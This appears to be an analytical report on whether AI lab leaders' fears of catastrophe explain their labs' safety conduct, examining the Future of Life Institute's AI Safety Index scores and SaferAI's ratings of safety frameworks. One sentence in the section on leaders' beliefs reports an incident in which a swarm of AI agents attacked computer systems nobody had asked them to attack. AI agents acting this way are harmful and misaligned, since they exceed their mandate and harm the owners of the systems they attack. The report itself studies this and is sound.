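# Measuring AI labs' safety conduct and testing whether leaders' beliefs explain it

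## The causal question and four obstacles to answering it

About nine companies build the world's most capable general-purpose AI systems, or recently did and are still trying to. People in the field call them labs, although most are ordinary businesses. Some of the people who run them say that future AI could kill everyone. Others call this a distraction, or say nothing about it. The labs also differ in their safety conduct, meaning what they do to reduce harm from their AI systems. This includes how hard a lab looks for dangerous abilities in a new model before release, how well it guards the model against theft, and whether it holds the model back when a test goes badly.

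Leaders' differing beliefs might explain why their labs behave differently. The claim to test is that a lab run by a leader who fears catastrophe behaves more safely than the same lab would under a leader who does not. Testing it would mean comparing Anthropic under its chief executive, Dario Amodei, with a hypothetical Anthropic that had the same money, staff, customers and rivals but was run by someone who finds talk of extinction silly. Nobody can observe that second Anthropic, and comparing the real one with Mistral does not test the claim, because the two labs differ in more than their leaders' beliefs. If the claim is true, the public has reason to care whom a lab's board hires. Otherwise, a chief executive's sincere fear offers little protection, and outsiders should look to law and incentives instead.

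### From belief to score

An outsider can't see a leader's beliefs or most of a lab's conduct. The leader's beliefs influence what the lab does, the lab discloses some of what it did, and an outside body publishes a score based on those disclosures. The leader's stated beliefs about AI risk may differ from what the leader privately thinks.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a case that shows the difference between conduct, disclosure and stated belief. The delay in training was conduct, publishing an essay about it was disclosure, and Amodei's warnings in the essay were stated belief. If a rival had delayed a model for just as long and told nobody, its conduct would have been equally careful, but no grader could have given it credit.

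The most detailed scorecard (an outside body's published grades for several companies on common criteria) is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its staff concede that they must assume official company reports are truthful, and that poor transparency and poor practice are hard to tell apart because companies control what they disclose. A leader's fear could therefore raise a lab's score without changing its conduct, for example, if a worried chief executive likes publishing about safety.

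### The nine companies

The nine companies the institute grades are the obvious sample for testing the claim. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that adds a public purpose to a company's duties. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a growing share of its board. Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes at roughly 25%. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and is now a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, though he has since sounded more optimistic.

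Google DeepMind is part of Google, so its leader could be either Demis Hassabis, who heads it, or Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Hassabis signed the same statement and often discusses extreme risks, whereas Pichai said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. The same ambiguity exists at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg has described deception by AI as a longer-term, theoretical risk, while Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence lab, warned before joining that such systems could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons. xAI's leader is clearly Elon Musk, who founded it and whose company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. He has been calling AI an existential threat since 2014.

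Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. According to the Future of Life Institute, no other head of the nine companies signed it. Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models, rarely discusses superintelligence in public, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French company, is the clearest sceptic of the group and says that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics".

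### Which belief?

"Fearing catastrophe" covers several beliefs that a leader can hold in almost any combination. One is how likely catastrophe is, and Amodei and Mensch are far apart on that. Another is how soon powerful AI will arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks it makes sense now, because AI has advanced far faster since the summer by helping to build its successors. He was worried in both years, but his view of the timing had largely changed, although he also cited an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

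Leaders may also differ on whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. Fortune (2026) reported Musk's testimony, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that AI "could kill us all" and that OpenAI's story began with an insult from Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Page had allegedly called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. This is Musk's account as the plaintiff, and it does not establish what Page thinks. Still, a leader could coherently expect machines to supplant people and not mind. Researchers who asked only for a probability would mistakenly count that leader as worried.

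The belief that most complicates the simple story is that things will go better if one's own lab is in front. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI launched that December. In a February 2016 email telling a colleague to raise OpenAI's pay offers, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. At trial, he recalled that Google had had all the money, computers and talent, with "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

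Musk was already known for fearing AI when Altman pitched to him, so Altman's email may have told him what he wanted to hear. Musk had less reason to pretend in a note about salaries. The pattern later recurred. Hagy (2023) describes two men who agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and, for that reason, were racing each other to build superintelligent AI.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a small mathematical model of how this can happen. *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. This means a team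 does not care who wins when *e* = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals this loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if μ is at least *en*. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero at an enmity of 0.25, one half at 0.5, and three quarters at 1.

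The model values disaster at 0 and one's own success at 1, so a leader who thinks disaster is far worse than losing has a low *e* and takes more care, while one who thinks a rival's victory is nearly as bad as disaster has a high *e* and takes less. Both would call themselves terrified. The model is simplified. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity and that the race happens once, and it can't be used to estimate how large the effect is in a real lab. But it does show that we can't infer more caution from more fear without knowing what the leader is afraid of.

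Leaders who want to be ahead do not usually talk about enmity. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful lab in the lead pulls others towards its practices, though he grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, speaks for a group of forecasters who also take the danger very seriously but want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing on its own terms, arguing that racing gives up some safety for advantage and makes opponents more likely to race too. A study that recorded only how frightened each of these people is would put them in the same group.

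### Rival causes

Several other things could make a lab careful or careless, whatever its leader thinks. One is competition. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by putting 338 people into two-player races. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and earned more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

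Players facing a 90% ceiling chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60%. A separate measure of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either, but the rival's last move did. In the fullest statistical models, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with nearly double the odds of an unsafe reply. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The researchers turned to these patterns after the predictions they had registered in advance failed, so the patterns still need further testing. Players also risked their own winnings, whereas a lab risks other people's lives. If the pattern does carry over to labs, a frightened leader in second place could run a less careful lab than a relaxed leader in first.

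Law is another cause, and it binds the labs it covers whether or not their leaders are afraid. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Revenue and size matter because safety teams cost money. The type of customer also matters, since a bank may demand assurances that the user of a free chatbot might not think to ask for. Staff can press for caution or quit. Country can matter a good deal too. The Future of Life Institute judged that Z.ai's rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than the company's own safety leadership.

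Some of these causes also influence leaders' beliefs. Such causes are called confounders, and they can make beliefs and conduct vary together even if neither causes the other. For example, a government might discourage executives from dwelling on extinction and require labs to check their models for forbidden content instead of catastrophic dangers. Labs there would then have unworried leaders and do little testing for catastrophic dangers, and replacing a leader with a worried one might change nothing.

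Reverse causation means that a company's position or conduct shapes its leader's beliefs. Mensch comes close to alleging this when he says that some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would lock out smaller competitors. The suspicion applies equally to Mensch, who runs a smaller competitor and has good commercial reasons to find the fears exaggerated.

Self-selection means that people worried about AI risk found or join certain labs, so a leader's worry and a lab's cautious habits can appear together even if the worry doesn't cause the habits. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and he reports that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Those employees would still be there if a sceptic took over tomorrow, but in a comparison between companies, their caution would look like an effect of the leader's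 belief. Amodei's beliefs may well have caused all this by leading him to start such a lab, but the claim being tested is about how leaders' beliefs affect the way labs are run.

### The experiment nobody can run

A clean test would randomly assign leaders to a few hundred labs from a pool of worried and unworried candidates, then observe each lab's conduct from the inside for several years. With enough labs, random assignment would make the two groups similar at the start in country, revenue and staff. A lab's position also could not have shaped its leader's belief, because the leader held that belief before being assigned. A later difference in conduct between the groups would therefore be the effect of having a worried leader. It could not be attributed to worry alone, since worried candidates might also differ from the rest in training or temperament.

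Labs also copy one another. Amodei writes that companies become much more interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down say it won them over to another lab. If he is right, a worried leader also makes rival labs safer, so comparing labs would understate the leader's effect.

Four obstacles make this experiment infeasible. Companies decide what outsiders can see, which creates an error in measuring conduct called disclosure bias. Leaders may adopt beliefs that suit their company's position. Leaders' beliefs are also correlated with other causes of conduct, called confounders, because founders and boards choose who runs a lab rather than leaving it to chance. And there are only about nine labs. Choosing leaders at random would address convenient beliefs and confounders, but not disclosure bias or the small number of labs. If a coin toss assigned each lab a leader with one of two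 beliefs, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, the three backed by a big internet company's money, would all land in the same group one time in four. Any effect of that money on safety would then be mistaken for an effect of belief.

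## Expert-graded report cards: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The Summer 2026 edition gives each of the nine labs a single score for safety conduct on a scale from 0 to 4.3, ranging from 0.33 for Mistral to 2.66 for Anthropic. These scores are seriously flawed for testing whether leaders' beliefs explain labs' conduct, because the Index gives labs credit for having leaders who say they are worried.

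The Future of Life Institute also takes a side in the debate about AI risk. Its home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and a link for visitors who want to take action. It issued the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that Z.ai's chief executive signed. Its staff hope the Index will create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. None of this makes the grades wrong, since a group that campaigns for safer cars can still run a good crash test. But the Index grades are the opinions of seven people rather than measurements, so it matters more who chose the questions and who answered them.

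### How the institute arrives at a grade

The staff first choose indicators. For Summer 2026 they used 37, keeping 35 from the previous edition and adding two, and sorted them into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests that labs ran on their current models, for example whether outsiders examined a model before release.
- Current Harms (nine) takes in safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military work.
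- Safety Frameworks (four) concerns each lab's published policy for limiting catastrophic risks. Its criteria come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates those policies itself.
- Existential Safety (four) is about plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (four) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (ten) is a mixed bag. It includes what a lab reveals about its models, which voluntary commitments it has signed, how it lobbies, and what its leaders say about extreme risks.

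The staff then choose companies, mainly by their standing in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. They also want at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which may be why they included Mistral. They kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though it had no model in the top ten at the time.

Next they gather evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, testimony and news reports. They also emailed the labs a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so Anthropic's delay in training later that year doesn't affect its grade. The staff put the evidence into grading sheets, which list the facts about each company under each indicator. Some entries are counts. For example, the staff counted publications since 2023 that were relevant to extreme risks, and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from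 Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four. Most entries are prose, and a reader has to judge what they show overall.

Seven unpaid reviewers assign the grades. Five are professors who work on AI, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook. The others are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer grades only the domains that suit their expertise. They give each company one letter grade per domain and decide which indicators count most, because the institute sets no fixed weights. Written scales describe what each letter means. In Safety Frameworks, for example, a lab gets an F if it has no credible framework. The scales are absolute, so every lab could in principle get an A.

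The staff then convert the letter grades to numbers (A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F) and average the reviewers' grades within each domain. They average the six domain scores to get the overall score, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four in Governance counts for a twenty-fourth of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing counts for a sixtieth.

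The institute rounds scores down when it converts them to letters, so xAI's 0.65 becomes an F although it is much closer to a D-. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the institute's table, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, although the accompanying text calls it a C+. The step from F to D- is 0.7, about twice the size of any other step, so scores at the bottom of the table depend heavily on whether a reviewer thinks a lab has done nothing or next to nothing.

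### The Summer 2026 scores

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
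| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The labs' scores fall into groups. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all above 2, Meta is 0.69 below the lowest of those three, and the other five are below 0.9. Some differences within a group mean very little. For example, Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, and the two would have tied overall if one reviewer, in a domain graded by five, had given Alibaba Cloud a grade one step (0.3) higher.

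Existential Safety is the domain closest to what frightened leaders say they fear, and it has the worst grades, with no lab above a D+. The reviewers found that even the top three labs had "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling much more capable AI, and credited them mainly for research and for helping outside researchers. xAI got an F, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, despite Musk's long-standing fears. If fear of extinction strongly shaped what labs do, one would expect its effects to appear in this domain first.

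Under Current Harms, reviewers marked Meta down partly for a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, and xAI for reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of others, including minors. These harms are serious, but there is no obvious reason why a leader who expects AI to end humanity would be better than a sceptic at preventing them. Including them in an overall score makes it harder to detect any effect of leaders' beliefs on the conduct those beliefs should influence.

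A researcher could instead decide in advance to use only Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. Averaging the published letter grades in those three domains gives Anthropic 2.10 and OpenAI 1.97, so Anthropic's lead shrinks from 0.38 to about 0.13. xAI rises from seventh to fifth. The letter grades are too coarse for these averages to be reliable, but they show that the choice of domains affects the scores and rankings, so a researcher should make that choice before seeing the grades.

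### Four editions

The Index is hard to use as a time series, which would let researchers compare a lab before and after it changed leaders or its leader changed their mind. The institute has published four editions, but it has changed the companies, the indicators and the panel along the way. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), seven reviewers graded six companies on 42 indicators. In Summer 2025, six reviewers graded seven companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators. In Summer 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

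| Company | December 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

In the first year, OpenAI's score rose by almost a full grade point and Anthropic's by more than half of one. Both companies improved sharply in the domain first called Transparency and Communication and later Information Sharing, where Anthropic went from a D+ to an A- and OpenAI from a D- to a B. If the first edition averaged its domains as the latest one does, that domain alone accounts for at least 60% of Anthropic's rise. Both companies may have become much more open. But the institute had also renamed the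 domain and dropped several indicators from the Index, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the gain came from those changes.

The two latest editions are easier to compare, because 35 of the indicators are the same and six of the reviewers served on both panels. Even so, several changes of method could have moved the scores:

- The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, both belong to Current Harms. They cannot explain xAI's fall, since xAI already had an F in that domain.
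- The staff began asking labs about their financial and other ties to outside evaluators. This may have contributed to Anthropic and OpenAI both falling from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment.
- Meta began answering the survey and xAI stopped. Answering it is itself an indicator.
- Two reviewers left and one joined, which matters most where there is little to grade.

DeepSeek's Governance grade fell from a D to an F, yet the Summer 2026 sheets list no whistleblowing policy and no reported retaliation or leaks. The Future of Life Institute notes that in such cases some reviewers saw nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents. A change in the mix of reviewers could therefore lower a lab's grade even if the lab did nothing differently.

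So a change of 0.1 or 0.2 between editions is weak evidence of a change in conduct. xAI's drop of 0.52 is stronger evidence, because its grades fell in four domains. The institute could resolve much of the doubt by asking the current panel to regrade an old set of sheets.

### Marks for worrying aloud

Information Sharing contains an indicator of stated belief, Extreme-Risk Transparency and Engagement. It covers whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could be catastrophic, and how often, specifically and prominently they say so. The evidence is speeches, interviews, essays, testimony and signed statements. Technical papers and safety frameworks do not count because other indicators cover them. The sheet describes Anthropic's leaders as historically among the most consistent communicators of extreme risk. Its entry for Mistral quotes Mensch dismissing the pursuit of human-level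 AI as a "pseudo-religious endeavor".

Another indicator records whether anyone at the company endorsed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, as did six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. The indicator lists nobody from the other five companies.

The scale for the whole domain works the same way. A lab gets a D if, among other things, its "messaging downplays risks", and an F if it misleads the public about them. If a chief executive sincerely concludes, after careful thought, that extinction is very unlikely and says so, a reviewer who disagrees would have reason to mark the company down, even if it tested its models more carefully than any other lab.

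This makes the Index circular as a test of whether belief affects conduct. If nine labs behaved identically except that some of their leaders talked about catastrophe, those leaders' labs would get higher marks in Information Sharing, and therefore higher overall scores. A researcher who compared stated belief with overall score would conclude that worried leaders run safer labs, even though the difference in scores came only from what the leaders said.

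The size of this effect depends on how reviewers weigh the indicators. If they weigh all ten in the domain equally, the two about belief make up a thirtieth of the overall score, so going from an F to an A on both would add 4/30, or about 0.13. That is roughly the gap between DeepSeek and Mistral, but only about a third of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Reviewers are free to weigh the two more heavily, however. If they all let the leaders' messaging decide the whole domain, its grade could go from an F to an A, which would raise the overall score by 0.67. The true effect is somewhere in between, and outsiders cannot narrow it down because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

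The institute makes a reasonable case for these indicators. It argues that labs know more than anyone else about what their systems can do, so a leader who speaks frankly helps governments and the public prepare. On this view, a public warning is itself a kind of safety conduct, which may well be a good reason to reward it on a report card. But rewarding warnings doesn't help someone who wants to know whether they go together with other safety conduct.

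The choice of reviewers adds to the difficulty. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the seven reviewers, initiated the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the grading sheet lists which companies' leaders signed it. This does not mean he graded unfairly, but nobody on the panel appears to share Mensch's view, so any tendency among reviewers to trust leaders who share their fears would favor those leaders' companies.

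### The scores without Information Sharing

The simplest fix would be to remove the two problematic indicators, but outsiders can't do that because reviewers grade whole domains. They can instead remove the entire Information Sharing domain. This also removes eight indicators that provide some information about disclosure or conduct, such as whether a lab reports serious incidents to governments, but that loss is acceptable for the present question.

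The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so multiplying it by six gives their sum. Subtracting the Information Sharing score and dividing by five gives the average of the other five. The institute publishes domain scores only as letters, but it rounds down, so each letter covers a narrow range. Anthropic's B+ in Information Sharing means a score of at least 3.3 and less than 3.7. Its six domain scores sum to 6 × 2.66 = 15.96, so the other five average between (15.96 − 3.7)/5 = 2.45 and (15.96 − 3.3)/5 = 2.53.

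| Company | With all six domains | Without Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.45–2.53 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.14–2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.81–1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.24–1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.78–0.84 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.52–0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.20–0.26 |

The results hardly change. The top four and the bottom three each keep their order. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were already nearly tied, are now indistinguishable. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was 0.38 and is now between 0.26 and 0.40. Among the top four, only the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta clearly narrows, from 0.69 to between 0.49 and 0.63.

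Averaging the printed letter grades is cruder because the letters are rounded. It gives the top four 2.40, 1.98, 1.80 and 1.00, in the same order. It also puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, but this swap comes from the rounding, since it occurs even with all six domains included.

The Winter 2025 ranking is less robust to removing Information Sharing. xAI was fourth with 1.17 and Meta sixth with 1.10. Assuming that the Future of Life Institute averaged and rounded in the same way, Meta would have been fourth without that domain, with a score between 1.12 and 1.18, while xAI and Z.ai would both have scored between 0.94 and 1.00. The institute lists Meta's climb from sixth to fourth among its key findings for Summer 2026, but on the other five domains Meta was already fourth in Winter 2025. Its average on those domains still rose by between 0.06 and 0.20.

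Meta is an obvious case for studying whether new leaders change a lab's safety conduct, because it reorganised its AI leadership in 2025. According to the grading sheet, Meta has since put more emphasis on catastrophic risk. Its Information Sharing grade then rose from a D- to a D+, perhaps partly because Meta had started to answer the survey. But anyone who used the overall scores to test whether the new leaders made Meta safer would partly be measuring what those leaders said.

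Stated beliefs also come up in the Existential Safety domain, where reviewers credited Meta for starting to engage with extreme risks and faulted several other labs for showing little sign of doing so. It is hard to tell how much the reviewers were grading plans and how much they were grading attitudes. With that domain removed as well, Anthropic scores between 2.64 and 2.84, OpenAI between 2.24 and 2.42, Google DeepMind between 1.94 and 2.09, and Meta between 1.38 and 1.66. The top four again stay in order. Lower down, the ranges for xAI and DeepSeek now overlap, as do those for DeepSeek and Mistral.

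The ranking of the leading labs in Summer 2026 therefore does not depend on points for publicly expressing concern. Researchers can use this ranking if they work from the recalculated scores and ignore small differences.

### Talk and practice

The institute's staff concluded in their Summer 2026 key findings that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". They named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as labs whose public messaging does not match their behaviour.

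The evidence is mostly about lobbying. Despite Hassabis's warnings, Google was "largely uncooperative on policy", according to reviewers, and a trade association it belongs to opposed SB 315, an Illinois bill on frontier AI safety. OpenAI endorsed the bill, but its co-founder Greg Brockman also co-founded Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against what it calls burdensome regulation, including compulsory safety testing before release. An OpenAI executive says the company itself does not fund such groups. In 2024 Musk personally supported SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, but xAI has stayed silent on most legislation. Anthropic is not on the institute's list, and reviewers credited it with generally supporting safety laws. But according to the grading sheet, even Anthropic has weakened its pause pledge while its warnings have grown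 sharper.

This evidence is useful but narrower than the finding suggests. Nobody calculated how closely statements track practice across the nine labs, and lobbying is only one part of a company's behavior. A lab could oppose every safety bill and still guard its models well. The Google example also depends on who counts as the leader. If Hassabis is sincere but Google's executives decide its political strategy, the mismatch shows a limit on his power rather than insincerity.

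The finding is awkward for the institute because the index awards marks for stated commitments, which may be an unreliable guide to practice. This is a minor problem for a report card meant to encourage good behaviour of all kinds, but a more serious one for a researcher who uses the overall score to measure conduct.

### What a panel sees and what it hides

A checklist could replace the reviewers and would be easy to repeat, but companies could easily satisfy it on paper. Meta's internal whistleblowing policy scores 8 out of 10 on the grading sheet for its provisions on AI safety. The sheet also records that Meta obtained an emergency ruling that stopped a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with fines of $50,000 per breach. Reviewers considered both facts together and gave Meta a D+ for Governance. That approach seems right, and it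 is hard to write a rule in advance that would do the same.

Reviewers can also use judgement to fill a gap in the record. The sheet lists no public stance by OpenAI on SB 53, California's law on frontier models, but it cites a letter in which OpenAI urged the state not to add its own requirements to federal ones. Reviewers treated OpenAI as an opponent of the law. They may well be right, but another panel could have read the same sheet and left OpenAI's stance blank.

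Nobody outside the institute can reproduce the scores, because it publishes its evidence and the averages but not the individual grades or the weight each reviewer gave to each indicator. It also doesn't report how closely the reviewers agreed, so the scores have no margin of error and readers can't tell whether the 0.27 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is more than noise. The staff acknowledge a tension between expert discretion and consistency, and say that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

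Reviewers also know which company they are grading. Someone who admires Amodei's candour might interpret ambiguous evidence about Anthropic generously in every domain. Removing the Information Sharing domain would then not remove the effect of his stated beliefs. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the comments do not seem to come from admirers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing extreme risks "sensible but entirely inadequate", and another blamed the company for undermining safety frameworks across the industry.

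The grading sheets are public, so another group could fairly easily test how much a lab's grade depends on who is grading it. The group could recruit a second panel with several members who think extinction from AI is far-fetched, remove the two indicators about leaders' beliefs, and have the panel grade every remaining indicator separately. The gap between the two panels' scores would be a first estimate of the graders' influence.

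## Scores of published safety policies, and why scorecards disagree

SaferAI, the French nonprofit whose criteria the Index borrows, rates only companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on catastrophic risks. Its ratings cover less than the Index does, but it explains its scores much more fully. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria and gives a reason for every score.

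This helps anyone studying leaders' beliefs, because a chief executive can't earn points by expressing worry in a speech. But a framework is only a promise, and Stelling and colleagues concede that they may underrate a lab that works carefully but writes little down, and overrate one that promises a lot and doesn't deliver.

The scores apply to the policies of 2025. Anthropic's, for example, is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute.

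### From a policy to a percentage

The scoring standard comes from Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), who adapted risk management from older high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, to advanced AI. A company that followed their advice would first list the ways its models could do great harm and keep looking for ones nobody had thought of. It would then decide how much risk to accept and turn that decision into pairs of thresholds. One in each pair is a level of danger, such as the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network. The other is a level of protection, such as enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model. If a model reaches the level of danger, the company must reach the level of protection or stop. The company would also choose its safeguards in advance, test them, and settle who makes decisions and who checks those decisions.

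SaferAI scores a framework on whether it commits the company to these steps. Its criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards) and risk governance.

A researcher scores each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the company doesn't mention the matter, and 50% means it describes a structured approach with important gaps. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will", because a framework is supposed to let outsiders check later whether the company did what it said, and they can't do that if it only said it might consider something.

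SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. Two researchers did the first round of scoring, one of them covering all of risk governance, and two more then checked every score for consistency. For each of the 780 scores, SaferAI published the relevant quotations, its reasoning and advice on how to improve, more than 100,000 words in all. A reader who thinks a score is unfair can find the exact sentence they disagree about, which isn't possible with the Index.

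The criteria have different weights, which are found by multiplying the weights at each level of the scorecard. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the weights for risk governance in an evidence sheet from July 2025. Governance counted for a quarter of the total score, decision-making for a quarter of governance, and naming an owner for each key risk for a quarter of decision-making, so that last criterion made up one sixty-fourth of the total. xAI scored 75% on it, which added about 1.2 points out of 100 to its total, and Anthropic scored 25%.

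### How much risk is too much?

For example, some criteria cover risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept. To do well on the first of these, a company has to state its tolerance clearly for every kind of risk it covers, though it may do so in words or with a scenario.

Meta got the top score, 75%, for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI got 50%. It gives a figure for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but sets no tolerance for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind got 10%. Its thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", but it doesn't define "heightened" or "severe".

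The next criterion is harder to meet because it requires a probability as well as a severity. A company might, for example, say it will accept no more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. None of the twelve companies states anything like this. OpenAI scored 10% for defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it never says what chance of such harm would be acceptable. Nearly every company scored zero for explaining how it arrived at its tolerance. Over all the criteria on setting a tolerance, Meta's score falls to 22%, OpenAI's to 16% and xAI's to 13%. Almost all the others are below 10%.

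These results don't fit well with the idea that leaders who fear AI produce careful policies. Musk fears AI, but xAI sets no limit on the risk of losing control of it. Google DeepMind, under Hassabis, explicitly declines to set one for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend). Meta has the best score, although Zuckerberg sounds the least worried of the three.

But the criterion favors Meta more than it appears to. Google DeepMind is the only one of the twelve companies that covers all four areas of risk SaferAI suggests, and a lab that covers more risks has more tolerances to define. It leaves misalignment out because, as it openly says, its thresholds there are exploratory. Meta got its 75% for the easy part, naming the outcomes it wants to avoid.

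### The 2025 scores

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
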